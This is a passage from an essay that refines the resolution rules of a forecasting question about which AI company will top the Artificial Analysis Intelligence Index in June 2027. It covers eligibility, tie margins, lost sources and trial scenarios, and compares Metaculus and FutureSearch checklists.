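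"The end of June" is still too vague. CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026) lists a Polymarket market as closing at midnight UTC on 30 June, but under the rules on the same page, the ranking is checked at noon Eastern Time that day, 16 hours later.

Even an exact time leaves a problem with late launches. If a company releases a model on 29 June, the buyer can use it in July, but the index may not have a score for it by the 30th. Polymarket's rules for a market on xAI's next model, in Polymarket Explorer's *next xai model arena debut*, allow up to seven days for a first score to appear. Version 5 borrows this idea by separating the date for availability from the date for reading the scores:

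> Which company will have the highest-scoring eligible model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index? A model is eligible if, at noon Eastern Time on 30 June 2027, any US business can buy access to it at a published price or download it, without an invitation or waitlist. The scores are those in the index's main table at noon Eastern Time on 7 July 2027. Results at every effort setting on sale count, including results with a fallback to another eligible model from the same company. Estimated scores do not count.

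### Ties and unlisted winners

Version 5 doesn't cover ties. Polymarket usually breaks them alphabetically, and Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* shows this rule applied to full model names, including suffixes such as "-thinking". The rule always produces a winner, but it doesn't help the buyer judge which of the tied models is better.

Another way to handle a tie is to resolve every contract No, as Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* would have done if two models had tied for first place on Arena. The displayed prices for Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok were 88, 9 and 5 cents. They added up to $1.02, which implied no chance of a tie. Displayed prices can include a trading margin, so this doesn't prove that traders ignored the rule, but a "No clear leader" option would have let them price a tie separately. Robinhood's *Best AI this week*, a contract from August 2026, uses the same tie-breaks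 as Kalshi's TOPMODEL.

"No clear leader" can also cover leads that are too small to matter. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, treats models within 1 point of each other as tied, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). For the Intelligence Index, the earlier estimate of random error implies that a gap must be about 2.2 points to be significant at the 95% level. The index displays whole numbers, so a displayed lead of 3 points can be anything from just over 2 to just under 4, which makes 3 points a reasonable minimum.

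On 27 October 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by 58 to 57, and a day later Google led Anthropic by 59 to 58. Under the 3-point rule, the answer on both days would have been "No clear leader". In mid-November, Anthropic led Google by 6 points, 65 to 59, so Anthropic would have won. The rule stops a one-point change from moving the win directly from one company to another, but close calls remain because displayed leads of 2 and 3 points give different answers.

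The question also needs an option for a company that nobody expected. Polymarket has used both placeholders and a general option for all others. On Orrery's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, "Company G" and "any other company" each show a price of 50 cents and no trading volume. Two such options make the list harder to understand, and the prices are obviously not forecasts. The draft uses only "Another company" and adds no names after opening. Version 6 is:

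> Which company will lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the end of June 2027? The options are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Another company and No clear leader. A company leads if its best eligible model has a displayed score at least 3 points above every other company's. Otherwise the answer is "No clear leader". Eligibility, settings and reading times are the same as in version 5.

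### Revisions, lost sources and the final decision

Version 6 still fails if the table disappears before the reading or changes after it. Later revisions don't count in Kalshi's contract on Arena's top model, and the draft uses the same rule. The week between 30 June and 7 July already gives Artificial Analysis some time to correct mistakes.

Polymarket's contracts have different rules for the permanent loss of a source. Under the contract reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, Polymarket would use "another resolution source", while the contract in Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* would resolve No. Annulling the question avoids both choosing a replacement late and giving a loss to people who correctly predicted a high score.

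Finally, someone has to rule on whatever remains. Metaculus doesn't allow questions to give this authority to their authors, and the draft leaves it to the platform's staff. Version 7 is the finished question:

> Which company will lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the end of June 2027?
>
> The purpose of this question is to help a business choose one AI provider in July 2027 for a year of office work and programming.
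>
> The options are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, "Another company" and "No clear leader".
>
> 1. A model is eligible if, at 12:00 PM Eastern Time on 30 June 2027, any US business can buy access to it at a published price or download it, without an invitation or waitlist.
> 2. Scores are read from the index's main table at 12:00 PM Eastern Time on 7 July 2027. A company's score is the highest among its eligible models.
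> 3. Results at every effort setting on sale count, and so do results with a fallback to another eligible model from the same company. Estimated scores do not count.
> 4. A company wins if its displayed score is at least 3 points above every other company's. Otherwise the answer is "No clear leader".
> 5. The index's label decides which company made a model. All companies not listed above count as "Another company".
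> 6. Changes to the table after the reading do not count.
> 7. If the table is unavailable at the reading, the first reading possible by 31 July counts. If there is none, the platform annuls the question.
> 8. If the publisher renames, moves or revises the index, the version it presents as its main index at the reading counts. If no version covers both office work and programming, the platform annuls the question.
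> 9. The platform's staff decide anything these rules leave open. They use the purpose only to choose between plausible interpretations.

### Four trials

Suppose first that a developer enters many variants of a model. Only a company's best score counts, so the five places Anthropic held in Arena's top eight in mid-November 2026 would help it no more than its highest place alone. Replacing one variant with another doesn't matter either. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that when a new setting of Google's Gemini 4 Neon joined Arena's web development board in late November, the old one left. That could have spoiled a question about the old setting but not one about Google.

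The developer can still benefit from luck. If a single model's index score has a standard error of 0.8 points, the best of ten equally good variants will score about 1.2 points too high on average. The draft mostly holds up in this case, because 1.2 points is too little to turn a true tie into a 3-point lead, though it could make a rival's lead look smaller.

In the second trial, some of the index's tests saturate in spring. Suppose one company leads by 4 points on every test, and then both companies reach 100% on tests that make up 40% of the index. The overall lead falls to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points, and the answer will probably change to "No clear leader". The question still resolves, but the buyer can't tell whether the companies are equally good or the tests have become too easy. Artificial Analysis can replace the saturated tests, as it did with GPQA Diamond, but rule 8 doesn't require it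 to before July.

The third trial is a change of weights in May. This is realistic because Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and reweighted the index on 16 June 2026, two weeks before the end of the month. A publisher's plans are also a poor guide to timing. In September, Artificial Analysis brought forward some changes it had planned for version 5, according to a copy of its announcement in the newsletter The Code.

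The Code's copy gives the category weights at that time as 30% for agents, 20% for coding, 30% for general ability and 20% for scientific reasoning. Version 5 has four equal categories. Suppose a company leads by 10 points in the first category and 6 in general ability but trails by 4 in each of the others. Ignoring the changes to the tests themselves, its overall lead is

0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.2 points

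with the old weights and 2 points with equal ones. The answer would change from that company to "No clear leader" although neither company's models had changed. The draft survives only in the sense that it still resolves.

Last, suppose a company keeps its leading model from the public. If that model would score 75, the company's best model on sale scores 66 and a rival sells one that scores 70, the rival wins. That is the right answer for the buyer, but not for a policy analyst who wants to know which company is ahead. Rule 1 also excludes a model sold only to approved customers, and a large buyer might easily get approval, but the draft still works for its chosen purpose.

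### What the clauses cost

Version 7 has about 260 words, up from 14 in version 1. If 100 forecasters each spend five extra minutes on the rules, that adds up to more than eight hours. They also have more to predict, including whether Artificial Analysis will change its index and whether the leader's margin will reach 3 points. A platform with standing rules on revisions, outages and who decides could drop rules 6, 7 and 9 and save about 50 words.

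Long rules don't necessarily keep people away. By 15 June 2026, Polymarket's market on the best model at the end of that month had $15.01 million in volume, according to CryptoSlate, even though its rules covered when to check the source, how to break ties and what to do if the source was unavailable. The market for the end of December had very similar rules but only $10,000 in volume and 89 traders in the copy on Polymarket Explorer. The difference probably has more to do with when people looked at the markets than with the wording. But many traders may read only the title, so the final draft's title names the index instead of referring to the "best AI model".

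### Comparison with published checklists

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* is a guide for people who give questions to AI forecasting agents. It matches Metaculus's guidelines on the basics but differs on what happens when something goes wrong.

| Advice | Metaculus | FutureSearch | Rules in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define what counts | Yes | Yes | 1–5 |
| Name the source | Yes | Yes | Title, 2 |
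| Put the date in the text | Yes | Yes | Title, 1, 2 |
| Plan for a lost source | Yes | – | 7, 8 |
| Settle who decides | Yes | – | 9 |
| Copy the fine print word for word | – | Yes | – |

They also seem to disagree about how much detail is enough. FutureSearch considers "When will Anthropic IPO?" already unambiguous. Metaculus recommends imagining that a clairvoyant has to answer the question, and a clairvoyant might still ask whether it means the day Anthropic sets the share price or the first day of trading.

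FutureSearch's warning about fine print applies even to simple markets. The copy of Polymarket's June 2026 rules on Polymarket Explorer orders models first by Arena rank, while the version in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* orders them directly by score. Summarising either as "first on Arena" would omit that difference.

Neither checklist helps much with choosing the 3-point margin. The 2019 guide by Lagerros and Goldhaber helps a little more because it warns about badly chosen thresholds. Metaculus asks question writers to explain why a question is important, which can reveal that they haven't decided who needs the answer.

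FutureSearch also suggests giving a question to AI agents before opening it and reading their reasoning. If the reasoning is about what the question means instead of what will happen, the criteria are too loose. In this draft, "published price" in rule 1 and "main index" in rule 8 are the phrases most likely to cause this problem.
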